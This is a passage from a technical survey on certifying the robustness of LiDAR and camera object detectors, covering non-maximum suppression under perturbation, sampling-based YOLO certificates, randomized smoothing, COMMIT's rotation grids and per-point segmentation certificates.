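The code printed with the paper also has an error in the last layer. A negative weight turns a high input into a low output, so a sound lower bound must combine positive weights with lower bounds and negative weights with upper bounds. The earlier layers do this, but the last one computes its lower bound from only the lower bounds of its inputs, and its upper bound from only the upper bounds. If it subtracts one feature from another and both lie between 1.0 and 1.1, the result can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, but the code computes 0 for both bounds. Cheng's lemma is still valid, and the error is easy to fix, but a loss of zero from this code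 does not prove that the condition holds.

The larger gap is that nobody has bounded how much the features can change when points move. The guarantee covers all sweeps whose features change by at most 0.001, but this may not include every sweep with points shifted by 1 cm, or even 1 mm. PIXOR's input records the density of points in 10 cm cells, and a 1 cm shift could move about half of all points into a different cell. Each crossing changes the input abruptly, which may well change the features by more than 0.001. Running the network on many shifted sweeps would show how large the changes typically are, but certifying the detector against real point shifts would still require sound bounds through the voxel grid and the main part of the network.

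## Non-maximum suppression under perturbation

According to *LipSSD*, the steps a detector certificate has to cover include non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes. A perturbation can leave a raw box unchanged and still cause NMS to delete it, so proving that the box stays accurate is not enough.

### The rules of NMS

*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) gives pseudocode for standard NMS. The algorithm moves the highest-scoring box to the output, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it reaches a threshold, and repeats until no boxes remain. Detectors usually drop low-scoring boxes and treat each class separately.

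For a proof, it is easier to describe the result than the loop. Liu and colleagues, in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, use three rules, where ι is the lowest acceptable score and η is the NMS threshold:

- Every output box has a score of at least ι.
- If NMS deletes a box with a score of at least ι, the output contains a box of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least η with the deleted one.
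- Any two output boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

If no two scores are equal, exactly one output satisfies these rules. If two overlapping boxes tie, the result depends on how the software sorts them, so a certificate has to allow for both outcomes.

NMS never adds or moves a box, so if every raw box above the score threshold provably matches a real object, every box in the final list does too. Proving that no object is missed is harder, because NMS can delete the box that the proof relies on.

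### How a small score change can lose a lorry

Suppose a lorry occupies the stretch of road from 0 to 10 m. The detector outputs two boxes for it. The NMS threshold and the IoU needed for a match are both 0.5.

| Box | Span | Score | IoU with the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10.5 m | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| B | 3.8 to 13.8 m | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The boxes share 6.7 m and together cover 12.8 m, so their IoU is 0.52. NMS keeps A and deletes B. If a perturbation raises B's score by 0.03, to 0.81, NMS keeps B and deletes A instead. Neither box has moved and A still scores 0.80, but the final list contains only B, which does not count as a match. The reported box leaves out the 3.8 m of the lorry nearest to a vehicle approaching from the 0 m end.

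The YOLO property in Ladner and colleagues' competition would still hold here, because it only requires one good box among the raw outputs.

There is a limit to how bad the surviving box can be. If A has an IoU of a with the object, the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU means that any box able to delete A has an IoU of at least a + η − 1 with the object. In the example, that is 0.36. With an NMS threshold of 0.7 it would be 0.56, so any box that deleted A would itself be a match. More generally, let τ be the IoU needed for a match. NMS cannot lose an object if one raw box always has the right class, a score of at least ι and an IoU of at least

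1 + τ − η

with the object. This condition requires no comparison of scores. But a higher NMS threshold leaves more duplicates, and B would now survive alongside A. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, point out that any fixed threshold forces a trade-off between recall and precision. With the common YOLO setting of η = 0.45, the condition would require an IoU of 1.05 for τ = 0.5, which is impossible.

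Boxes that barely overlap A can also determine whether it survives. Suppose B scores 0.81 and a third box, C, spans 7 to 17 m and scores 0.90. C deletes B, and A survives because its IoU with C is only 0.22. If C's score drops to 0.79, B is processed first and deletes both A and C. A proof based only on pairs of boxes has to assume the worst case, in which nothing deletes B.

Softer versions of NMS reduce the problem but don't remove it. Soft-NMS multiplies the lower score by exp(−IoU²/σ) instead of deleting the box. With σ = 0.5, A's score drops from 0.80 to 0.46 when B outscores it, which is still above Autoware's threshold of 0.35. A second higher-scoring box with the same overlap would lower it to 0.27. Gilg and colleagues replace NMS with a learned correction that lowers a box's score according to its overlap with higher-scoring boxes. That correction also changes abruptly when two boxes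 swap ranks.

### A probabilistic check of the full YOLO pipeline

Liu and colleagues check the final list of boxes from large, unmodified camera detectors. Their method estimates the range of raw outputs by sampling, then uses a solver to find the possible results of NMS within that range.

The method first runs the network on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image and records the largest change in each output value. These changes set the proportions of a region around the original output. The method then runs the network on another 5,000 copies and scales the region by the smallest single factor that makes it contain all their outputs. If the first batch changed a box's score by at most 0.02 and moved its centre by at most 5 pixels, and the scale factor is 1.2, the region allows changes of up to 0.024 and 6 pixels.

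Estimating only one factor keeps the number of samples manageable. To ensure with probability 1 − β that at most a share α of perturbed outputs fall outside the region, the second batch needs at least

(2/α) ln(1/β) + 2 + (2/α) ln(2/α)

samples. With α = β = 0.0099, that is about 2,000. An established sampling method that bounds each of the network's 25,200 boxes separately would need more than 11 million.

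The next step looks for a safe set of boxes. Box i belongs to this set if two conditions hold for every output in the region:

- Box i has the right class, a score of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the labelled object.
- No box whose IoU with the object is below τ can delete box i. Such a box would need the right class, a score at least as high as box i's and an IoU of at least η with it.

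If the set contains at least one box, the final list always includes a match, because either box i remains or the box that deletes it is also a match. The test is conservative because it requires the same box to qualify for every output in the region and does not account for a third box deleting a box that would otherwise delete box i.

To find the safe set, the method solves an optimization problem for each box. Let τ₁(i) be the lowest IoU that box i can have with the object, or 0 if its class or score might fail. Let τ₂(i) be the lowest IoU with the object among all the boxes that could delete box i, or 1 if there are none. The final list then always contains a box of the right class whose IoU with the object is at least

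max over i of min{τ₁(i), τ₂(i)}.

In the lorry example, suppose the boxes stay in place and each score can change by up to 0.03. For A, τ₁ is 0.86 and τ₂ is 0.45, because B might delete it. For B, τ₁ is 0.45. The bound is therefore 0.45, so the method cannot certify the lorry at τ = 0.5. If scores can change by only 0.005, B reaches at most 0.785 while A never falls below 0.795, so B can no longer delete A and the bound rises to 0.86.

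The solver avoids dividing by the union the same way Elboher and colleagues do, and uses binary search to find the highest IoU that every allowed box reaches. A quick check first rules out most boxes, so the NMS step takes an average of 4.9 seconds per labelled object.

However, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix does not fully implement these conditions, because it compares each candidate only with competing boxes whose class is uncertain. In the lorry example, both boxes are certainly lorries, so the procedure would never test whether B can delete A, and it would return a bound of 0.86. The conditions are sound and the missing comparisons are easy to add, but the published results are reliable only if the software already includes those comparisons.

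The last step, refinement, deals with outputs in the region that the network never produces. If the solver finds an output that loses the object, the method estimates its distance from the nearest real output. If the distance is at most 0.01, the method reports the object as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts a ball of that radius out of the region and runs the solver again. The nearest sampled output is usually farther away than the nearest real one, so the method draws 2,000 more samples and lowers the estimate according to how much the outputs vary. One round raised the bounds on IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, but each round lowers the guaranteed share of perturbations and the confidence by about one percentage point each.

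The region includes cases where A's score falls while B's rises, but a perturbation may well lower both and leave their order unchanged. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly could tighten the region with less computation.

### What the 98% guarantee means

With 37,000 samples and one round of refinement, certifying an object guarantees with at least 98% confidence that at least 98% of the perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution leave a matching box in the final list. In the main experiments, each pixel value changed independently by a uniformly random amount of up to 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two grey levels in an ordinary image.

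Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO networks on 100 images containing 527 labelled objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. To check the results, they ran each network on a million random perturbations per object. The table shows the results for the largest YOLO11 network they tested, with τ = 0.5.

| Largest pixel change | Objects that survived all million trials | Share of these that the method certified |
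|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 390 of 527 | 94.9% |
| 2/255 | 379 of 527 | 85.2% |

The method also certified a few objects that failed at least one trial. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 2% of perturbations to fail.

A 2% failure rate is high for driving. At 20 frames a second with fresh noise in each frame, the detector would lose the object every 2.5 seconds on average. If each of the 27 vehicles and pedestrians in an average nuScenes frame had a separate guarantee with this failure rate, up to 54% of perturbations could still make the detector lose at least one of them.

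The guarantee offers no protection against an attacker, who can choose a perturbation from the remaining 2%. The effects of random pixel changes on a score largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that all shift it in the harmful direction. If a score depended equally on all 1.2 million values in a 640-by-640 colour image, an attacker could change it about 1,900 times as much as typical random noise does. In the YOLO tests, the bounds on IoU differed by an average of 0.39 to 0.53 from the IoU that a targeted attack reached.

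A much simpler test can give the same statistical guarantee by running the whole detector, including NMS, on random perturbations and checking whether the final list still contains the object. If more than 2% of perturbations lost the object, the chance of 194 trials without a failure would be less than 0.98¹⁹⁴, or just under 2%. So 194 successful trials are enough for the same claim, and 37,000 would support a success rate of about 99.99%.

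The analysis of NMS is still valuable because it works for any region of outputs. If sound bound propagation supplied the region, the same conditions would certify robustness to every perturbation in the set. The sampling version should also be fairly easy to adapt to LiDAR, since it doesn't use the network's internals. The adaptation would need a realistic distribution of point errors and a solver that handles rotated boxes.

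### Merging boxes instead of deleting them

Cheng avoids the problem by replacing NMS near the vehicle with non-max-inclusion. Like NMS, this algorithm starts with the highest-scoring box and finds the others that overlap it strongly, but it then outputs one box that contains the whole group instead of deleting the others.

In the lorry example, merging gives a box from 1 to 13.8 m whether A or B scores higher. Every raw box above the score threshold lies inside some output box, so a proof needs only one good raw box whose score never falls below the threshold and doesn't have to compare scores. The containment lemma can then give the margin needed to cover the real vehicle. The software should add this margin before merging, because the merged box may have a different heading from the box that the lemma applies to.

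Merging can produce oversized boxes. PIXOR makes a prediction for every 0.4 m cell, so a single vehicle can have up to 20 boxes to merge. Cheng found that the merged box may need to be 60% wider and 30% longer than the highest-scoring one, or about 5.9 by 2.9 m for a predicted car of 4.5 by 1.8 m. Adding the margin of 0.55 m on each side from the earlier example with a 10° heading limit would make the box about 4 m wide, which is wider than a 3.5 m lane. With the 2° limit, it would be about 3.4 m wide and would just fit.

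Some of this growth is avoidable. Cheng's prototype enlarges the width by 10% and the length by 5% at each step until the box contains the whole group, so it may widen a box that only needs to be longer. Computing the smallest enclosing rectangle would give tighter boxes.

Non-max-inclusion also makes false alarms more likely. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, a stray box can be twice as long as the main box and still join its group, which could extend a car's box by a whole car length. A detector using this algorithm would need a separate proof that such boxes stay below the score threshold.

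### Rotated boxes and crowded scenes

The solver used for YOLO relies on boxes with horizontal and vertical edges, whose shared area is the shared width times the shared height. Two rotated boxes overlap in a polygon with up to eight corners, and the number of corners changes as the boxes turn. To prove that B cannot delete A, a verifier may need an upper bound on their overlap as both boxes move. *COMMIT*'s theorem gives a lower bound on the overlap with a fixed box, so it helps only with the comparison between B and the label. Dividing the headings into small intervals should help too, but each pair of boxes then has many combinations of intervals to check.

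A deletion rule based on the distance between box centres would be much easier to verify, because it needs only the two ground coordinates of each centre, but a single distance threshold cannot suit both pedestrians and lorries. A verifier can also skip the overlap calculation whenever it can determine from the scores alone that box B never outscores box A.

In crowded scenes, NMS may delete a good box because it overlaps the correct box for a neighbouring object. *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019) illustrates this with a photograph of racehorses running side by side, where NMS removes correct detections because the horses overlap in the image. LiDAR detectors have an advantage because solid objects do not overlap when seen from above. The correct boxes for two parked cars have an IoU of zero, however closely the cars are parked.

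Pedestrians are harder because small errors matter more. Suppose two people stand side by side with their centres 0.5 m apart, and the detector gives each a box 0.8 m wide. The boxes have an IoU of 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. If an error shifts each box 12 cm toward the other, the IoU rises to 0.51, and NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one person's box. A proof for a crowd would therefore need tight bounds on position as well as on scores. Non-max-inclusion would instead merge the two boxes into one. This is safer for a planner that only has to avoid the area, but misleading for software that predicts where each person will walk.

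### Detectors without NMS

CenterPoint can remove duplicates more simply by using its heatmap. It keeps a position only if that position scores higher than its neighbours, for example the eight surrounding cells. A score change can still move the peak to a neighbouring cell with a worse box, but the competing cells are known in advance, and comparing them requires no IoU calculation.

Suppose every cell in a group around an object predicts an acceptable box throughout the perturbation set. The detector must find the object if, for every perturbed sweep, the highest score in the group exceeds both the threshold and every score in the ring of cells just outside the group. The highest-scoring cell in the group is then a peak, whichever cell it is. Because the proof does not require the peak to stay in one cell, it also works for a car on the border between two cells.

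Peak picking can still miss pedestrians in crowds. Two pedestrians whose centres fall in neighbouring cells can produce only one peak, and in a heatmap with 32 cm cells this can happen even when they stand 0.6 m apart. A long vehicle can instead produce two peaks, in which case a designer may want to run NMS as well.

Set prediction moves duplicate removal into the network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes 3DETR, a detector with a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. Each query uses attention to gather information from the scene and outputs one box and its class. Training assigns each real object to a single query and teaches the others to output no object there. If the only step after the network is a score threshold, the proof only has to show that one query always has a good box and a high enough score.

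Gilg and colleagues noted in 2023 that such detectors needed many times more training iterations and performed worse than comparable detectors with NMS, and that they still produced some duplicates. The gap may be closing. *Leveraging Transformer Decoder for Automotive Radar Object Detection* (2026) reports the best results so far on one radar dataset, the only one tested, with a design that uses no NMS. Some transformer detectors still use NMS, however, such as Autoware's TransFusion, which runs it after the network.

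The attention layers are now the harder part to verify. The transformer benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, which take 32-by-32-pixel images and are only about 60% accurate. The benchmark's designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. A proof could also fail because a different query takes over the object, even though the final list stays correct.

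Another option is to train a network to perform NMS. Hosang and colleagues did this for camera images, using only the boxes and their scores as input, and *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies the idea to 3D boxes. A verifier could treat this network as extra layers of the detector, but it would then have to bound a learned function of many boxes instead of applying three known rules.

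Peak picking therefore looks like the best target for a first proof, because it adds only score comparisons to a convolutional network. Set prediction would require much better bounds for attention.

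## Smoothing a whole 3D detector with random noise

Randomized smoothing runs the trained detector on many noisy copies of a sweep and uses only the final boxes, so it needs no bounds for voxels, convolutions or NMS. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from labels to boxes in camera images, and *COMMIT* later applied it to 3D detectors. Both methods certify the smoothed detector rather than the original one.

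### Why the mean fails for box coordinates

A smoothed classifier can take a majority vote, but a detector outputs numbers, such as the distance to a car. The obvious way to combine the numbers from many noisy copies is to take their mean. Let f(x) be one of these numbers for the sweep x, and let g(x) be its mean when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every coordinate. If f always lies between l and u, the mean after a change δ to the input is at least

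l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l) / (u − l)) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The upper bound is the same but with a plus sign before ‖δ‖/σ.

The problem is the factor u − l, the full range of values the detector could output. Autoware's base CenterPoint covers 76.8 m in each direction. Suppose σ is 0.25 m, ‖δ‖ is 0.22 m, and every noisy copy puts a car exactly 20 m ahead. The bounds on the mean still run from 33 m behind the vehicle to 60 m ahead. They are this wide because the formula uses only the mean, and copies that put the car at the far edges of the map could produce the same mean.

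Outliers also distort the mean itself. If the detector places the car at 20 m in 98 copies and at 70 m in the other two, the mean is 21 m, while the median stays at 20 m.

### How far a median can move

Chiang and colleagues replace the mean with a percentile, usually the median. Let h_p(x) be the value that a share p of the noisy outputs fall below. For every change δ with ‖δ‖ < ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

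The proof replaces each copy's output with 1 if it is below some threshold and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the share of copies below the threshold, and because u − l is only 1, the earlier bound works well. Applying the bound at every threshold limits how far each percentile can move.

Suppose an attacker moves 500 points by 1 cm each. The ℓ2 norm of this change is ε = √500 × 0.01 = 0.22 m. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 m, ε/σ is 0.89, so the new median must lie between roughly the 19th and 81st percentiles of the outputs on the original sweep. If those outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the median can move by at most 9 cm. With the same ε, the attacker could instead move a single point by 22 cm, or all 20 points of a distant car by 5 cm each.

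The percentiles are estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate has to use slightly more extreme values. Among 2,000 copies, the lower percentile in this example is about the 371st-lowest output. For 99.999% confidence that the lower bound is valid, the method would use about the 297th-lowest instead.

### Turning a list of boxes into fixed outputs

The formula applies to one number at a time, but a detector outputs a list whose length and order can change between noisy copies of the input. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes into numbered slots and take the median of each coordinate in each slot. They fill empty slots with infinity and treat the class label as another coordinate. The label is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

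One unreliable detection can make the certificates fail for all the slots after it. Suppose three cars are 10, 20 and 30 m ahead, and the detector misses the nearest one in 30% of the copies. In those copies, the 20 m car moves into the first slot, the 30 m car into the second, and the third is empty. With the percentiles from the earlier example, the upper bounds become 20 m, 30 m and infinity. All three certificates fail, even though the detector found the two farther cars in every copy.

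Binning limits the damage by giving each class and each part of the image its own slots, so a dog that appears in only some copies does not affect the slots for cars. Chiang and colleagues divide the image into a 3-by-3 grid. A car near the border between two bins can still move from one to the other between copies.

Like Cohen and colleagues' Optimal_IoU, the method checks 16 boxes to find the worst IoU that the coordinate bounds allow. It also puts a denoising network in front of the detector. This does not weaken the guarantee, because smoothing can be applied to the denoiser and detector together as one function.

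The main test used YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO images, with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. It measured certified AP, a lower bound on average precision under any change within the budget ε, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Version of YOLOv3 | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | None |
| Smoothed, sorted by location | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, sorted and binned by location and class | 32.0% | 4.2% |
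| Same, without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

These were the first certificates for object detectors on large images, and they are weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.36 spread evenly over a 640-by-480 colour image changes each value by about a tenth of a grey level. The true robustness may be much better than 4.2%, since an attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall by only 1.1%. But that attack took 20 steps and estimated each direction from five noisy copies, so a more thorough attack might lower recall further.

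### When every point in the scene moves

The norm grows with the square root of the number of points that move. The table shows how this affects the median's bounds when each point moves by 1 cm and the noise is 0.25 m. The last column gives the minimum number of noisy copies needed for a lower bound with 95% confidence.

| Points moved | Norm | Percentiles that bound the median | Copies needed |
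|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 m | 34th and 66th | 8 |
| 500 | 0.22 m | 19th and 81st | 15 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 m | 4th and 96th | 80 |
| 6,500 | 0.81 m | 0.06th and 99.94th | 4,800 |
| 34,000 | 1.84 m | Useless | 37 trillion |
| 100,000 | 3.2 m | Useless | 5 × 10³⁶ |

Smoothing at this noise level falls far short of covering a 1 cm error in all 34,000 points of an average nuScenes sweep. Returning to the 19th and 81st percentiles would require raising σ to 2.1 m for 34,000 points and 3.5 m for 100,000. Noise that strong would scatter a car's points over neighbouring lanes.

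A proof about one object can be stronger if it counts only the points that can influence that object's box. The patch of road that PointPillars uses for one output contains roughly 6,500 points, by the earlier estimate. Sampling can handle that many points, but the bounds would be close to the most extreme boxes in the whole sample. Smoothing therefore works better against an attacker who shifts a few hundred points than against a small error that affects the entire sweep.

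The noise also never adds or removes a point, so the certificate does not cover even a single deletion.

### COMMIT's grid of rotations and distances

*COMMIT* instead certifies that the detector keeps finding a car directly ahead when the car turns about its vertical axis or moves closer or farther away. Turning a car by 30° moves its corners by 1.25 m, so for a car with 500 points the norm can reach 28 m, which is too large for a single application of the percentile formula to cover.

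The method instead divides the rotation into steps of 0.1° and smooths the detector separately at each one. Each step moves a corner of a 4.5-by-1.8 m car by at most 4.2 mm, so the combined displacement of 500 points is at most 9.5 cm in ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.25 m, the median output at any angle between two steps stays between roughly the 35th and 65th percentiles measured at the first step. The lowest and highest bounds over all the steps therefore hold for every angle in the range.

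Many of the detectors also use a camera, and pixel values and point coordinates need different amounts of noise. Let M_x be the largest distance between any image in the range and the nearest image on the grid, and M_p the same for point clouds. With separate noise levels σ_x and σ_p, the ratio ε/σ becomes

√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

If the point clouds contribute 0.38, as in the example, and the images contribute 0.3, the combined ratio is 0.48, and the bounds widen to about the 31st and 69th percentiles.

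The certificates require a limit on how much the data can change between two grid angles, and nobody can test all the angles in between. COMMIT assumes that within a small enough interval, no two scenes differ by more than the scenes at its two ends. The evidence for this is a set of plots for six locations in the simulator. The plots show distances between camera images, not point clouds, and they test rotation intervals of 0.06°, while the certificates use intervals of 0.1°. The certificates therefore depend on an assumption that is plausible for images but largely untested for LiDAR.

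### Laser returns that change as a car turns

The assumption is more doubtful for LiDAR because the laser beams keep their directions when a car turns. The points they record therefore fall on new parts of its surface, and a beam near the car's edge may suddenly miss it.

A 0.1° turn moves the car's rear corners sideways by about 4 mm. If neighbouring beams land 3 cm apart, the car's edge crosses a beam in about 13% of steps in each row. With 20 rows across the back of the car, at least one beam at that edge switches in about 94% of steps. A beam that switches from the car at 10 m to a wall at 30 m moves its point by 20 m. That one point raises ε/σ to 80, which makes the bound useless.

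If the detector ignores the order of the points, any one-to-one pairing gives a valid bound, so pairing points from different beams could reduce this distance. But a better pairing is unlikely to bring the norm below a metre when a return jumps across 20 m of road with few points on it. If the beam hits nothing, the cloud has one point fewer and no one-to-one pairing exists.

COMMIT does not explain how it pairs points between scans. Its theorem treats both scans as sets of the same N points, and its pseudocode computes the distance with a function that the paper does not describe. The mathematics works if the same points rotate rigidly with the car, but a real LiDAR would not record the same points after the car turns. For real scans, the method would need an extra step, such as voting over subsets, to handle points that appear and disappear.

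### What COMMIT certified

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers trained each detector on 3,500 simulated frames with added noise, then certified 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for distance. Each scenario has one car ahead, with or without buildings and pedestrians nearby. The scenarios come from 15 locations, and some differ only in the colour of the car, which LiDAR barely registers. That leaves 38 different combinations of location, buildings and pedestrians.

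One kind of certificate guarantees that the detector reports a car with a confidence score of at least 0.8. The other guarantees that the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. *COMMIT* reports the following certified shares in its AAAI 2025 version.

| Detector | Sensors | Score, rotation up to 20° | IoU, rotation up to 20° | IoU, rotation up to 25° | Score, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
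|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

For SECOND, the LiDAR-only detector, the certified share for IoU is 100% up to 20° and 0% at 25°. Its certified share for the score is 0% at every angle, mostly because the threshold is strict. At a threshold of 0.5, that share is 100% up to 25° and 62.9% at 30°, and Autoware's CenterPoint uses a threshold of only 0.35.

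The sudden drop in IoU reflects the bound more than the detector. COMMIT's IoU bound is loose when the heading is uncertain, and the scenarios are similar enough to fail together. When the researchers tried rotations in steps of 0.01°, the smoothed SECOND still passed in 96.8% of scenarios at 25°. For rotations, every detector's certified share in the first version falls to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, so none would meet Waymo's threshold of 0.7 for vehicles.

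The 100% figure is also in doubt. In an appendix to *COMMIT*'s first version, which reports certified IoU for 15 of the same 62 scenarios, SECOND scores 0% at 10°, even with an IoU threshold of 0.3. The two figures cannot both be right if the settings were the same. The appendix's results for the other detectors roughly agree with the main table.

Fusion helps less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector, is the only fusion model in the table with any certified IoU. It does much better than SECOND at 25° but worse at 20°. FocalsConv always detects the car confidently when the car turns, but its certified IoU is zero throughout. A vehicle needs a confident detection and an accurate box in the same scenario. The table reports the two separately, and for CLOCs at 20° those figures guarantee both in only 19.4% of scenarios.

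Even a certified score guarantees less than it seems to. The pseudocode takes the highest score of any box labeled "car", wherever that box is, so a confident false detection beside the road would count.

The AAAI version adds MVX-Net and leaves the earlier figures in the main table unchanged. One new entry, a certified share of 99.71% for MVX-Net's score under rotations up to 30°, is impossible. The certified share is a lower bound, so it can't exceed the 93.55% of scenarios in which the smoothed detector passed when the researchers searched for failures. There are also only 62 scenarios, and no whole number of them comes to 99.71%.

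The published pseudocode for choosing percentiles from samples also contains an error. It uses α as a confidence level but divides it by the number of intervals, as one would with an error rate. With 1,000 samples and 600 intervals, a lower bound on the 35th percentile should be about the 293rd-lowest value. Followed literally, the pseudocode gives about the 394th, which is above the percentile it is supposed to bound. The correction is simple, but the table is reliable only if the software already includes it.

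The AAAI version also explains that the distances were chosen because all the detectors were accurate below 10 m, but their performance had dropped sharply at 15 m. The guarantees therefore don't reach the roughly 16 m that a car needs to stop from 50 km/h.

### How much noise a detector can tolerate

More noise tightens the percentile bounds, but only if the detector still finds the car in the noisy copies. Noise of 0.25 m is more than ten times the range error of the nuScenes LiDAR. If points start out evenly spread within their cells, this noise leaves only about 20% of them in the same 32 cm pillar and 0.4% in the same 10 cm voxel.

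*Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (Qu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measures how Gaussian noise affects detectors on nuScenes. The paper's own detector, RSDNet, trains alongside a second network that learns to remove noise from RSDNet's internal features. The second network isn't needed after training, so it adds nothing to the running time.

| Detector | mAP without noise | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.15 |
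|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDNet | 66.7 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| FSHNet | 68.1 | 67.9 | 60.1 | 23.5 | 1.2 |
| RSDNet | 68.9 | 68.7 | 64.0 | 34.2 | 7.5 |

The researchers added the noise to each model's normalised input, and their formula uses the noise level τ as the variance, so τ = 0.10 does not mean 10 cm. The table therefore cannot show how these detectors would perform with COMMIT's noise of 0.25. It does show that they fail abruptly. HEDNet and FSHNet keep most of their accuracy at τ = 0.05 but almost none at τ = 0.15. Training against noise lets the detectors tolerate a higher τ, but their accuracy still collapses.

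The range of useful noise levels is therefore narrow and differs between detectors. When *COMMIT* raised the noise from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of scenarios in which CLOCs had a certified score of at least 0.8 rose from 50% to 79% for rotations up to 30°. For rotations up to 10°, the share in which SECOND had a certified score of at least 0.5 fell from 100% to 34%, and its certified IoU fell from 100% to zero.

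### The cost of smoothing

Smoothing multiplies the running time by the number of noisy copies. Qu and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.18 seconds per sweep for three detectors on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. At 0.16 seconds, the 2,000 copies that Chiang and colleagues used would take over five minutes for one sweep. Even 100 copies would take 16 seconds, so keeping up with 20 sweeps per second would require 320 such cards. COMMIT describes smoothed inference as efficient once a model is deployed, but that claim is hard to accept for a vehicle. Batching and faster detectors would reduce the running time, but probably not by a factor of several hundred.

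Using fewer copies also weakens the guarantee. The formula bounds the exact median over infinitely many copies, while the vehicle would use the median of a sample. With 100 copies, the sample median almost always falls between the 35th and 65th percentiles. Accounting for this in the certificate widens the bounds in the example with 500 shifted points from the 19th and 81st percentiles to the 10th and 90th.

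The certificates take much longer to compute, although this can be done before the vehicle is on the road. COMMIT runs the detector 1,000 times at each of 600 angles, or 600,000 times per scenario. At 0.16 seconds per run, that takes about 27 hours on one card, and 69 days for all 62 scenarios. Certifying every combination of 600 angles and 500 distances would take 300 million runs, or about a year and a half per scenario. Adding 100 sideways positions would bring this to 150 years, so the grid is practical only for one or two kinds of movement at a time.

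## Certifying segmentation one point at a time

Segmentation models are easier to certify than detectors in one respect. They give every input point one label, so a proof doesn't have to match boxes to objects or deal with NMS. The difficulty is the number of labels, about 34,000 for an average nuScenes sweep.

### One certificate per point

The simplest approach treats each point's label as a separate classification and applies the classifier's margin condition to it. The result is the share of points that are certified, instead of a yes or no for the whole cloud. Counting every uncertified point as misclassified is pessimistic, because a single attack may not be able to change all their labels. A deleted point has no label, so the certificate can only cover the points that remain.

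Lorenz and colleagues used 3DCertify in this way for part segmentation, where a model labels each point with the part of the object it belongs to, such as the wing of an airplane. They trained a PointNet on 64-point objects from ShapeNet-Part, a collection of 3D models with labelled parts. The table shows the share of correctly labelled points that kept their label under every rotation about the vertical axis.

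| Bounds on the rotated points | Within ±5° | Within ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Intervals refined by splitting | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| 3DCertify, Taylor bounds | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| 3DCertify, slower optimised bounds | 96.6% | 95.7% |

With 1,024 points, the share was still 95.5% at ±5°. That is surprisingly high, since 3DCertify certified only 37.1% of 1,024-point objects in the classification test at ±3°. One reason may be that PointNet's segmentation version labels each point partly from that point's own features, which don't pass through max pooling and so avoid its loose bounds.

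The two percentages also measure different things. If 4.5% of 1,024 points lack a certificate, that is about 46 points per object, so there may be few objects with every point certified.

### Why one uncertain point spoils a joint guarantee

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks, but it needs a way to deal with uncertain points. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) explains why two obvious approaches fail.

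One way to certify a whole cloud is to treat its full set of labels as a single class and take a majority vote over noisy copies. Suppose each of 2,048 points gets the right label in 99.9% of the copies, independently of the others. Only 13% of the copies then label every point correctly, so no complete labelling wins a majority. The other approach certifies each point separately and uses the smallest radius for the whole cloud. If the votes for even one point are split evenly, that point has no certified radius, so the cloud has none either.

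The solution, called SegCertify, is to abstain on uncertain points. The smoothed model gives a point a label only if that label's share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ. With noise of standard deviation σ, the certificate for all the labelled points covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ).

For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. Raising τ to 0.95 increases R to 0.41 but leaves more points without a label.

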